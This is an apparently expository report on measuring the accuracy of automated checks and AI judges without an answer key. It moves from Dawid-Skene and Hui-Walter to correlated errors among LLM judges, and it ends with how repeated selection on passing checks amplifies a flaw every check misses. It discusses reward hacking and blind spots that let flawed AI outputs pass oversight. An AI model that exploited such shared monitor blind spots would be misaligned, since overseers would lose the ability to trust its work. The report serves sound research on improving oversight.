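Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records. The problem looks circular. Anyone who knew the right answers could count each observer's mistakes, and anyone who knew the error rates could weigh the observers' answers and work out which was probably right. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they started from a guess and alternated between two steps. Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes these steps in the documentation for its own version:

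1. Use the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate the error rates again.

Statisticians call this a latent-class model, because the right answer is a hidden, or latent, class that each item belongs to.

Suppose that three checks are right about 90%, 80% and 70% of patches, that they make their mistakes independently, and that nobody knows any of this. The maintainers could start by treating the majority verdict as correct. Over many patches, the checks would match the majority 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. These figures overstate the accuracy of the two weaker checks, because each check's own vote helps to decide the majority. The next round gives more weight to the checks that did better, and its estimates are 88%, 82% and 72%. Later rounds of this method, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", gradually approach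 the true figures.

### Three checks without an answer key

A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose that half of the patches are good, and that each check is as accurate on good patches as on bad ones. Write a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, and write the truth T as +1 for a good patch and −1 for a bad one. A check's verdict V multiplied by T is +1 when the check is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the check's accuracy is p, the average of this product is

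a = 2p − 1

An accuracy of 90% gives a = 0.8, and a coin toss gives a = 0.

The maintainers can't see T, but they can multiply the verdicts of two checks. The result is +1 when the checks agree and −1 when they disagree. Because T × T is always 1, V₁V₂ is the same as (V₁T)(V₂T). If the checks are conditionally independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages. Writing E₁₂ for the average product of the first two checks' verdicts, this gives three equations:

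E₁₂ = a₁a₂, E₁₃ = a₁a₃, E₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a₁:

a₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃)

Suppose the first two checks agree on 74% of patches, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The average products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8. The same method gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4. These correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which the maintainers have found without knowing whether any single patch was good.

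The estimates need a lot of data. With 200 patches, chance typically moves each average product by about 0.07. If E₂₃ came out at 0.17 or 0.31 instead of 0.24, the estimate for the first check would be 98% or 85%. The method also fails if one of the checks is no better than a coin toss, because two of the products are then zero and give no information about the other checks.

A more basic problem is that a square root can be positive or negative, so three checks that are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as these three do. The maintainers must therefore assume that the checks do better than chance, which is the individual credibility that Lewis insisted on. They need to assume this of only one check, because the signs of the products then show whether the others do too. The assumption is usually safe for a test suite, but less safe for AI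 judges grading work that nobody can follow, because they might regularly prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a dull right one.

### Two tests for tuberculosis

With only two checks, the calculation fails because there is one average product and two unknown accuracies. Hui and Walter solved this by using two groups of people in which the disease is not equally common. Two tests divide each group into four categories: positive on both, negative on both, positive on only the first, and positive on only the second. Given the group's size, three of these counts are free to vary, so two groups give six. There are also six unknowns: how common the disease is in each group, and how often each test misses it or gives a false alarm.

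This method works only if each test has the same error rates in both groups and the tests' errors are conditionally independent. It also yields a second solution, which swaps healthy and diseased people. Hui and Walter ruled that out by assuming the older test had some practical value.

They tried the method on two tuberculosis tests, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a Missouri sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also tried both tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these patients and Tine 3.3%. The differences from the model's estimates are well within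 the margin of error.

This result is encouraging, although Hui and Walter didn't follow their own advice to use tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests on the arm, so a patient who reacts weakly to one might well react weakly to the other. If many patients had done so, the model would have underestimated how many cases the tests missed. The laboratory results suggest that it didn't, but without them nobody could have ruled this out.

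A software project could copy the design by running two checks on patches from a strong agent and a weak one. The assumption that each check has the same error rates on both agents' patches would be doubtful, because the strong agent's bad patches are probably subtler and the checks may miss more of them.

### Shared errors flatter the checks that share them

In the three-check example, the first check is wrong about 10% of patches and the second about 20%. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about 2%. Now suppose they are both wrong about 5%, perhaps because the same ambiguous bug report misled them. Each check is exactly as accurate as before, but the first two now agree more often and E₁₂ rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The formula then gives different accuracies:

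| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if checks 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Check 2 | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Check 3 | 70% | 70% | 68% |

The new estimates overstate the accuracy of the two checks that share errors and understate that of the independent check. Using these estimates, the maintainers would expect about one in 90 of the patches that pass the first two checks to be bad, when the real figure is one in 16. They would also follow the first check whenever it disagreed with both of the others, which the true accuracies don't quite justify. If they wanted to save money, they would probably drop the third check, the only one whose errors are independent.

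They can't tell from the calculation that anything is wrong, because some set of three accuracies will fit almost any three products. The formula would give an impossible answer, an accuracy above 100%, only if the first two checks were wrong together on more than 8.75% of patches. The first check is wrong on only 10% of patches, so the second would have to share nearly all of those mistakes.

With four or more checks there are more products than unknowns, so the maintainers can test whether the model fits. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, studied how well such tests of fit work. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. When they fitted a model that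 wrongly assumed independence, it usually overestimated the share of cases the two correlated tests caught, typically by about 9 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 40. It also tended to overestimate how often the other two tests gave false alarms.

The standard statistical checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the simulations, but they were much worse at finding the cause. They identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the uncorrelated pair 50% to 65% of the time.

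The three-check example suggests why. Suppose a fourth check is as accurate as the third and has independent errors, so the average product of their verdicts is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The distorted estimates imply an average of about 0.13. The third and fourth checks therefore agree more than the model predicts, which makes them appear to share errors, and someone who trusted this result would correct the wrong pair.

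Okkaoglu and colleagues conclude that these tools can't reliably find dependent tests. They say researchers would ideally use what they know about how the tests work to decide beforehand which ones are likely to share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this with four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests were of the same type and measured the same biological process, so the model allowed their errors to be correlated from the start. Maintainers can do the same for two AI judges built on one underlying model, but they may not know what data two different models have in common.

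### An error common to every judge

Shared error between two checks is a problem that a better model might fix. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect an error common to every judge from the judges' scores alone. Their proof concerns AI judges that give numerical scores, and takes only a few steps:

1. Write each judge's score for a patch as the patch's true quality plus that judge's error.
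2. Choose any amount h for each patch, as long as the amounts average out to zero.
3. Add h to the patch's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error.
4. The sum is the same, so every score is the same.

For example, suppose three judges score two patches:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' scores | 8, 7, 9 | 6, 5, 7 |
| First account: true quality | 8 | 6 |
| First account: errors | 0, −1, +1 | 0, −1, +1 |
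| Second account: true quality | 6 | 8 |
| Second account: errors | +2, +1, +3 | −2, −3, −1 |

In the first account, the second judge is a little harsh, the third is a little generous, and A is the better patch. In the second account, all three judges overrate A and underrate B, and B is better. Both accounts fit the scores perfectly. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result whichever account is right, so it can't show which one is.

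This doesn't contradict Dawid and Skene, because their model assumes that no such error exists. Afrin and Shihab allow for this when they say the judges' scores are not enough without outside evidence or extra assumptions. Conditional independence is one such assumption, and the scores can't show whether every judge makes the same error, which would violate it.

Disagreement between judges is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part plus an independent individual part. Averaging over more judges shrinks the individual part but not the shared part, and only the individual part makes the judges disagree. For example, suppose a panel of four judges has a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 1. The variance of its average error is 4.25, and its disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean score, is 0.75.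 A second panel of four has no shared error but an individual error variance of 9. Its disagreement is nine times as large, at 6.75, but it is more accurate, with an average error variance of 2.25.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to correct judges for a known tendency, such as favouring long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge? (2026)* finds that removing the effect of length improved rankings on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality. The same correction made rankings worse on SummEval, a set of human-scored summaries, where people rated longer summaries higher (a correlation of 0.79). A judge's preference for length may be an error or a sound judgement, and human scores were needed to tell which.

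### Two anchors

The maintainers therefore need an anchor outside the panel, just as caesium standards serve as the anchor for ordinary atomic clocks. Suppose they use a stronger AI model and treat the difference between its score and each judge's as that judge's error. If the anchor scores a patch 2 points too low, every judge will seem to have scored it 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single anchor is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and the anchor's noise has a variance of 4, the apparent shared error has a variance of 5, and it would be 4 even if the judges shared no error.

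Their remedy is to use two anchors that fail independently. Let e be the panel's average error on a patch, and let n₁ and n₂ be the anchors' own errors. Measured against the first anchor, the panel's error appears to be e − n₁, and against the second, e − n₂. Squaring either of these and averaging over patches includes the anchor's noise. But multiplying one by the other gives

(e − n₁)(e − n₂) = e² − en₂ − en₁ + n₁n₂

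If all three errors average zero and are independent, the last three terms also average zero, leaving the average of e², which is the variance of the panel's real error. In the example, if individual errors are small enough to ignore, the estimate falls from 5 to the correct value of 1.

The remedy requires the two anchors' errors to be uncorrelated, which is the same kind of assumption as in the three-check formula. If the errors have a covariance of 2, the n₁n₂ term adds 2 and the estimate is 3. Two related language models would therefore be a poor choice of anchors. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining an exact verifier with a judge that had no part in the panel. For patches, that might mean hidden tests and a later count of bug reports, though both could miss a fault that appears only with rare inputs.

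The method worked in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, where they had made the anchors independent. Suitable real anchors were harder to find. Two AI judges from different model families gave scores with a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other. Two anchors that both track quality and fail independently can't be negatively correlated, so at least one of these judges was unsuitable.

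Even with a good anchor, the method may need an impractical amount of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error on GSM8K, using the correct answers as one anchor and an AI judge as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was "valid but uninformative" because it was too high to exclude any possible error rate. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

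### What disagreement can prove

All these estimates depend on assumptions about how the judges' errors are related. Corrada-Emmanuel has developed a more modest method that needs no such assumptions. It checks whether any answer key could make every judge acceptable, given their verdicts. If none could, at least one judge is unacceptable, whatever the correct answers are.

Suppose two judges grade ten patches, and the maintainers want each judge to be right about more than half of the good patches and more than half of the bad ones. The first judge passes nine patches and the second passes two. If the second judge meets the requirement, at most three patches are good, because with four it would have needed to pass at least three. At least seven patches are then bad, and the first judge must have passed at least six of them, so it fails the requirement. The maintainers can therefore tell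 that at least one judge is unacceptable without looking at any patches. Under this requirement, they can draw the same conclusion whenever two judges' numbers of passes differ by at least half the number of patches.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tried this on three language models that had graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Claude Haiku marked 146 answers incorrect, Mistral Large 27 and GPT-4 Turbo 234. The last two counts differ by 207, more than half of 281, so the alarm went off for that pair. The answer key shows that both failed the requirement. Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of the 44 right ones. Claude Haiku met the requirement, but the alarm alone could not have shown that.

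The alarm gives no false positives if the questions have right answers. But it often understates the problem. In a later example, Corrada-Emmanuel compared two graders on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Their verdicts proved that at least one grader was at most 46% accurate on at least one type of answer. The lowest accuracy was in fact about 14%.

Unanimous judges never trigger the alarm, however wrong they are. If two judges return identical verdicts, those verdicts could all be correct, so the judges could meet any accuracy requirement. The simple version of the alarm can also miss judges who constantly disagree, because it only compares totals. Two judges might each pass five patches out of ten, with no patch passed by both. Comparing their verdicts patch by patch would show that exactly one of them is right about each patch, so they can't both be right more than half the time. Corrada-Emmanuel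 describes a second set of rules for such cases.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also propose using the three-check calculation as an alarm, because it can return impossible values when its assumption of independence fails. Their arithmetic data contain an example. Claude Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo said "incorrect" about the same answer more often than chance would predict, and so did Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo. If the three graders' errors had been exactly independent, Claude Haiku and Mistral Large would have had to do so too, but they did it only 12 times, when chance would predict about 14. A shortfall of two answers could easily be luck, though, and errors are almost never exactly independent on a finite test. An impossible value is therefore a reason to look closer, but it is much weaker evidence than the logical alarm.

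### How many expert reviews a judge can save

Most projects can afford a few expert reviews and could use them to correct a cheap AI judge's results. Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 patches. Experts review a random 100 of these and pass 60, while the judge passes 70 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate seems to be 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It improves on common practice, since *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat AI judges' verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections.

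The 10,000 verdicts make the first figure very precise, but the correction still comes from only 100 reviews. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that n reviews with the judge's help are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) reviews without it, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They proved that no other unbiased method can do better when the experts review a random sample and the verdicts are pass or fail. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is no higher than the success rate of the model it is judging. In that case, the judge can make 100 reviews worth at most 200, however many patches it grades.

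The saving is often smaller than that. Suppose 90% of an agent's patches are good, and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of all patches, wrongly failing 5% and wrongly passing another 5%. Half of the patches it fails are then good, so a failure is weak evidence about the agent. The correlation between the judge and the experts is only 0.44, and 100 expert reviews combined with the judge are about as informative as 125 without it. The agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of a judge's usefulness.

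Uncorrected verdicts can rank models in reverse order. This happens when several models correctly answer every question that the judge would get right, plus some that it would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this when they used Llama 3 70B, which was right about 79% of the questions in a general-knowledge benchmark, to supply the answer key for ten leading models. Its key put them badly out of order. Without further assumptions, a judge would have to agree with the experts more than 99% of the time to rank models that differ by two percentage points.

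In their experiments on this benchmark and on chatbot answers, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. The models were from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to any model as long as judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two to eight. That may be realistic for patches, since a judge that can run the code has an easier job than the agent that wrote it. But the limit falls again if the agent improves and the judge doesn't. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time can reduce the number of reviews by at most a factor of eight when the agent fails 40% of the time, and by at most a factor of two when the agent fails 10% of the time.

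## How independent AI judges are of one another

AI judges are cheap enough that a project could run nine of them on every patch, and developers also use panels of them to provide the reward in training. The value of the extra eight depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Researchers can't measure this from the verdicts alone, so they have measured it on questions with known answers.

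### The effective number of checks

Suppose that k judges score a patch and that their errors all have the same variance, v. If the errors are independent, the average of the k scores has an error variance of v/k. If the errors have a mean correlation of r between pairs of judges, the variance is larger:

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The effective number of checks is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

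effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Pollsters have the same problem, because ten people from one household usually tell them less than ten strangers would.

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. For five such judges, it is just under two. Adding more raises the effective number toward a limit of 1/0.39, or about 2.6, so even a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

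To apply the formula to verdicts that are either right or wrong, researchers mark each verdict 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, then correlate the judges' marks. The result measures how much the judges duplicate one another, not how accurate they are, so two effective votes from excellent judges can be worth more than nine from poor ones.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models' main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

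Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the task just described, and in AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
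| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted panel accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli got the predictions for ChaosNLI by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human labellers disagreed, and estimating how often each judge gave each answer at each level. Kohli then simulated judges that made mistakes at those rates but independently of one another. The predictions therefore allow for some items being harder for every judge. Using ten levels instead of three explained more of the shortfall, but at least 66% of it remained on every dataset.

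On MNLI, the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, but with independent errors they would have been right almost every time they agreed.

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' outputs hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

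Kohli also tried other ways of combining the same votes. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority on MNLI, at 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy. Weighting judges by their known accuracy helped even less. A third method, which chose weights to cancel out correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli therefore considers it unstable and puts the limit for stable methods at 11% of the gap.

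Running one judge many times does not replace a panel of different judges. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers that the same model gave to the same question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, now a rather old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets. That answer was wrong in 48% of those sets.

### When the answer key is a majority vote

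Kohli's answer key is also a panel's verdict, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. Afrin and Shihab showed that noise in an answer key looks like an error that all the judges share. Suppose that nine judges are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, that their errors are independent, and that the key is wrong on a random 10% of the questions. Whenever the key is wrong, most of the judges are marked wrong together. Their measured errors would then have a correlation of 0.39, the same as Kohli found on MNLI, and the nine judges would appear to be worth only 2.2 independent ones.

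Some of the shared errors in Kohli's study probably come from the answer key rather than the judges. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third and only 5 in the least ambiguous third. On average, 35% of the human labellers had given the panel's "wrong" answer to these items.

But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and scored them against the same key. These were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. Because the draws were independent for each item, ambiguity alone must have caused that reduction from ten, and the AI judges were worth considerably fewer. The low figure on RewardBench also suggests that ambiguity isn't the main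 cause, since its answers are supposed to be definite.

Another way to avoid the problem is to stop treating one label as correct. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares the spread of votes from 32 judges with the spread of human labels on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. If 60% of people say "implies" and 40% say "neither", a perfect panel would split the same way. The 32 judges matched the human spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By the usual right-or-wrong measure, they were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes, so using a single label made the panel look somewhat worse than it was, but by either measure it was worth fewer than four.

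### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models give different wrong answers to the same question, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions, from 71 models on about 14,000 questions and from 349 models on about 12,000.

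In the first set, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would probably attract many people too. But that doesn't explain why some pairs agreed much more than others. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

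Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as correct. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, and they overrated less accurate ones because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied similarity between a judge and the model it judges. Good models agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

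similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For instance, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree on about 65.3% of them. Both would be right on 64%, and both would happen to pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option instead of its final choice.

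Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, which had a key, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

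Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. If this continues, AI judges will become less independent just as people start to rely on them for work that is hard to check in other ways.

Errors in the answer key could also produce part of this trend. When the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This happens less often with weaker models. Goel and colleagues found that the questions' difficulty made only a slight difference, but that doesn't rule out errors in the key. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend needs testing on newer ones.

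### Judges from different families

Choosing judges from different developers would have done little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

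Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a larger difference between families and showed why it might not matter much. They used 15 open-weight models from five families. Their judges were simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to label claims as true or false. Pairing judges from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell but joint acceptance didn't.

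The reason is that two judges can both accept a false claim by coincidence as well as through a shared error. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, the first term is 4% however different the judges are. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the total from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but cutting each judge's error rate to 15% lowers the total to 6.8%. Swapping a good judge for a slightly worse one from another family could therefore increase shared errors.

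Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those verdicts are consistent.

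Choosing judges that work in different ways, and not just judges from different companies, may not make their errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They gave three recent language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, 84 of the items that Jev had got wrong most confidently. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type as Jev, the figure was 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

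This is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out that different designs could help. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed its training data, and the Decider is a modified language model that learned partly from labels written by an OpenAI model. The answer key may be wrong here too. Of Jev's confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and those people disagreed on 62 of them.

### What a panel is still good for

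An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), had found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli reconciles the two findings by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, whereas Kohli's panel failed to beat the best one. Kohli's own figures fit this explanation, since the panel was right about 72.0% of the MNLI items and the nine judges averaged about 67.5%.

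That is a good reason to use a panel, because researchers without an answer key don't know which judge is best. Kohli could identify the best judge only by using the human labels.

Choosing panel members for their differences can also help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. The replacements were much weaker individually, but the panels became considerably more diverse and up to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the strong judges that were removed had mostly duplicated the others. They needed an answer key to find these swaps.

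A more ambitious approach is to model the causes of shared error and remove their effects. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as the product of the answer's true quality and other hidden factors, such as its length, that influence several judges at once. The simpler version of their method has four steps:

1. Measure how the judges' scores vary together.
2. Separate the links between particular judges from the hidden factors that affect many of them.
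3. Decide which hidden factor is quality.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly their scores reflect that factor.

Across 12 benchmarks, this approach reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods, enough to lower a 20% error rate to about 15%. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit as the others, but did not test this one.

The third step is the weak point because Zhao and colleagues normally assume that quality influences the judges more than any other factor. If length influences every judge more than quality does, the method will select length instead and favour the judges most biased towards it. They therefore suggest using a small set of human ratings as an anchor when the assumption is in doubt.

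### Why pairs of judges don't settle the matter

The effective number depends only on how judges' errors correlate in pairs. But maintainers who reject any patch that fails a check need to know how many bad patches every judge misses, and the pairs can't tell them. Suppose that three judges each miss 20 of 100 bad patches, and that each pair of judges misses 8 of the same ones. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so they are worth two independent judges. Both of these panels fit that description:

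| Number of bad patches | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three judges | 8 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 24 |
| Missed by exactly one | 36 | 12 |
| Caught by all three | 56 | 64 |

If one objection is enough to reject a patch, panel A lets 8 bad patches through and panel B lets none through. If the majority decides, A still lets 8 through but B lets 24 through. Which panel is better depends on the voting rule, even though both panels have the same effective number.

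Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also measured the rate of joint failure directly in models available in mid-2026, on tasks where a program could check the answers. The models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

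| | Competition mathematics | Programming, checked by running the code | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Mean pairwise correlation | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Questions that every model got wrong | 17 of 330 | 5 of 63 | 0 of 130 |

The pairwise correlation between models was almost the same on the programming and science tasks, but the models all failed together on 8% of the programming problems and on none of the science questions. The larger number of models in the science test may explain some of this difference. The answer format also mattered. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for written answers, the models all failed together on 10 of them. But a panel of AI judges graded those answers, so some of the failures could be the judges' shared mistakes.

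On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together about 2% of the time, but they did so 5% of the time. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as Chen added more. Chen's explanation is that every model gets the same few problems wrong, so adding models doesn't help with those, just as adding checks doesn't help with a flaw that every check misses.

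Maintainers who want to know how often all their judges miss a bad patch therefore have to test the judges on patches already known to be bad. They would need many such patches, because even if none of 130 got past every judge, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If 10% of an agent's patches were sound and 3% of the bad ones got past every judge, a unanimously approved patch would have less than about an 80% chance of being sound, however many judges there were.

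## What selection on the checks does to their agreement

Studies of judges' shared errors have mostly used answers that were not selected for their judge scores. Developers, however, use judges to select outputs. They ask an agent for many patches and keep the one with the best score, or they train the next version of the agent to imitate the patches that passed. Metrologists never face this selection step. When developers select outputs with several checks, they discard most of the faulty outputs that pass only one or two checks and keep those that pass all of them.

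### Five checks and one shared flaw

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task a million times. One attempt in 1,000 is sound, one in 1,000 has a flaw that none of the project's five checks detects, and the rest are ordinary failures. Each check passes 90% of sound attempts and 30% of ordinary failures, and the checks' mistakes on these two groups are independent of each other.

The developers keep every attempt that passes all five checks. About 590 of the 1,000 sound attempts pass, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. All 1,000 flawed attempts pass, and so do about 2,425 of the 998,000 ordinary failures. That leaves about 4,000 attempts, of which 15% are sound. The developers train the agent to imitate these, run the checks again on its new attempts, and repeat.

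| Round | Attempts that pass all five checks | Sound share of what passes | Flawed share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 34% | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 89% | 17% | 83% |

The developers would conclude from the pass rate that training was going very well. The second round does improve the results, because it removes nearly all the ordinary failures. After that, almost all the remaining attempts are either sound or flawed. A sound attempt fails at least one check 41% of the time and a flawed one never does, so the ratio of flawed to sound attempts grows by a factor of 1.7 in every round.

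Without the flaw, the share of passing attempts that are sound would be 20% after one round, 98% after two and over 99.9% after three, so the checks are good enough for the job apart from one rare blind spot. Testing them beforehand would hardly reveal it. Out of 1,000 attempts known to be bad, about 3.4 would pass all five checks, compared with 2.5 if the checks' errors were independent.

The shared flaw limits the likelihood ratio of a unanimous pass. At the start, one unsound attempt in 999 has the flaw, so the limit is 999, which is too high to matter. After one round of selection, 29% of the unsound attempts have it and the limit is 3.4. In the third round, a unanimous pass is evidence against an attempt, lowering the probability that it is sound from 26% to 17%. Selection changes the mix of attempts but not each check's error rate on each kind of attempt.

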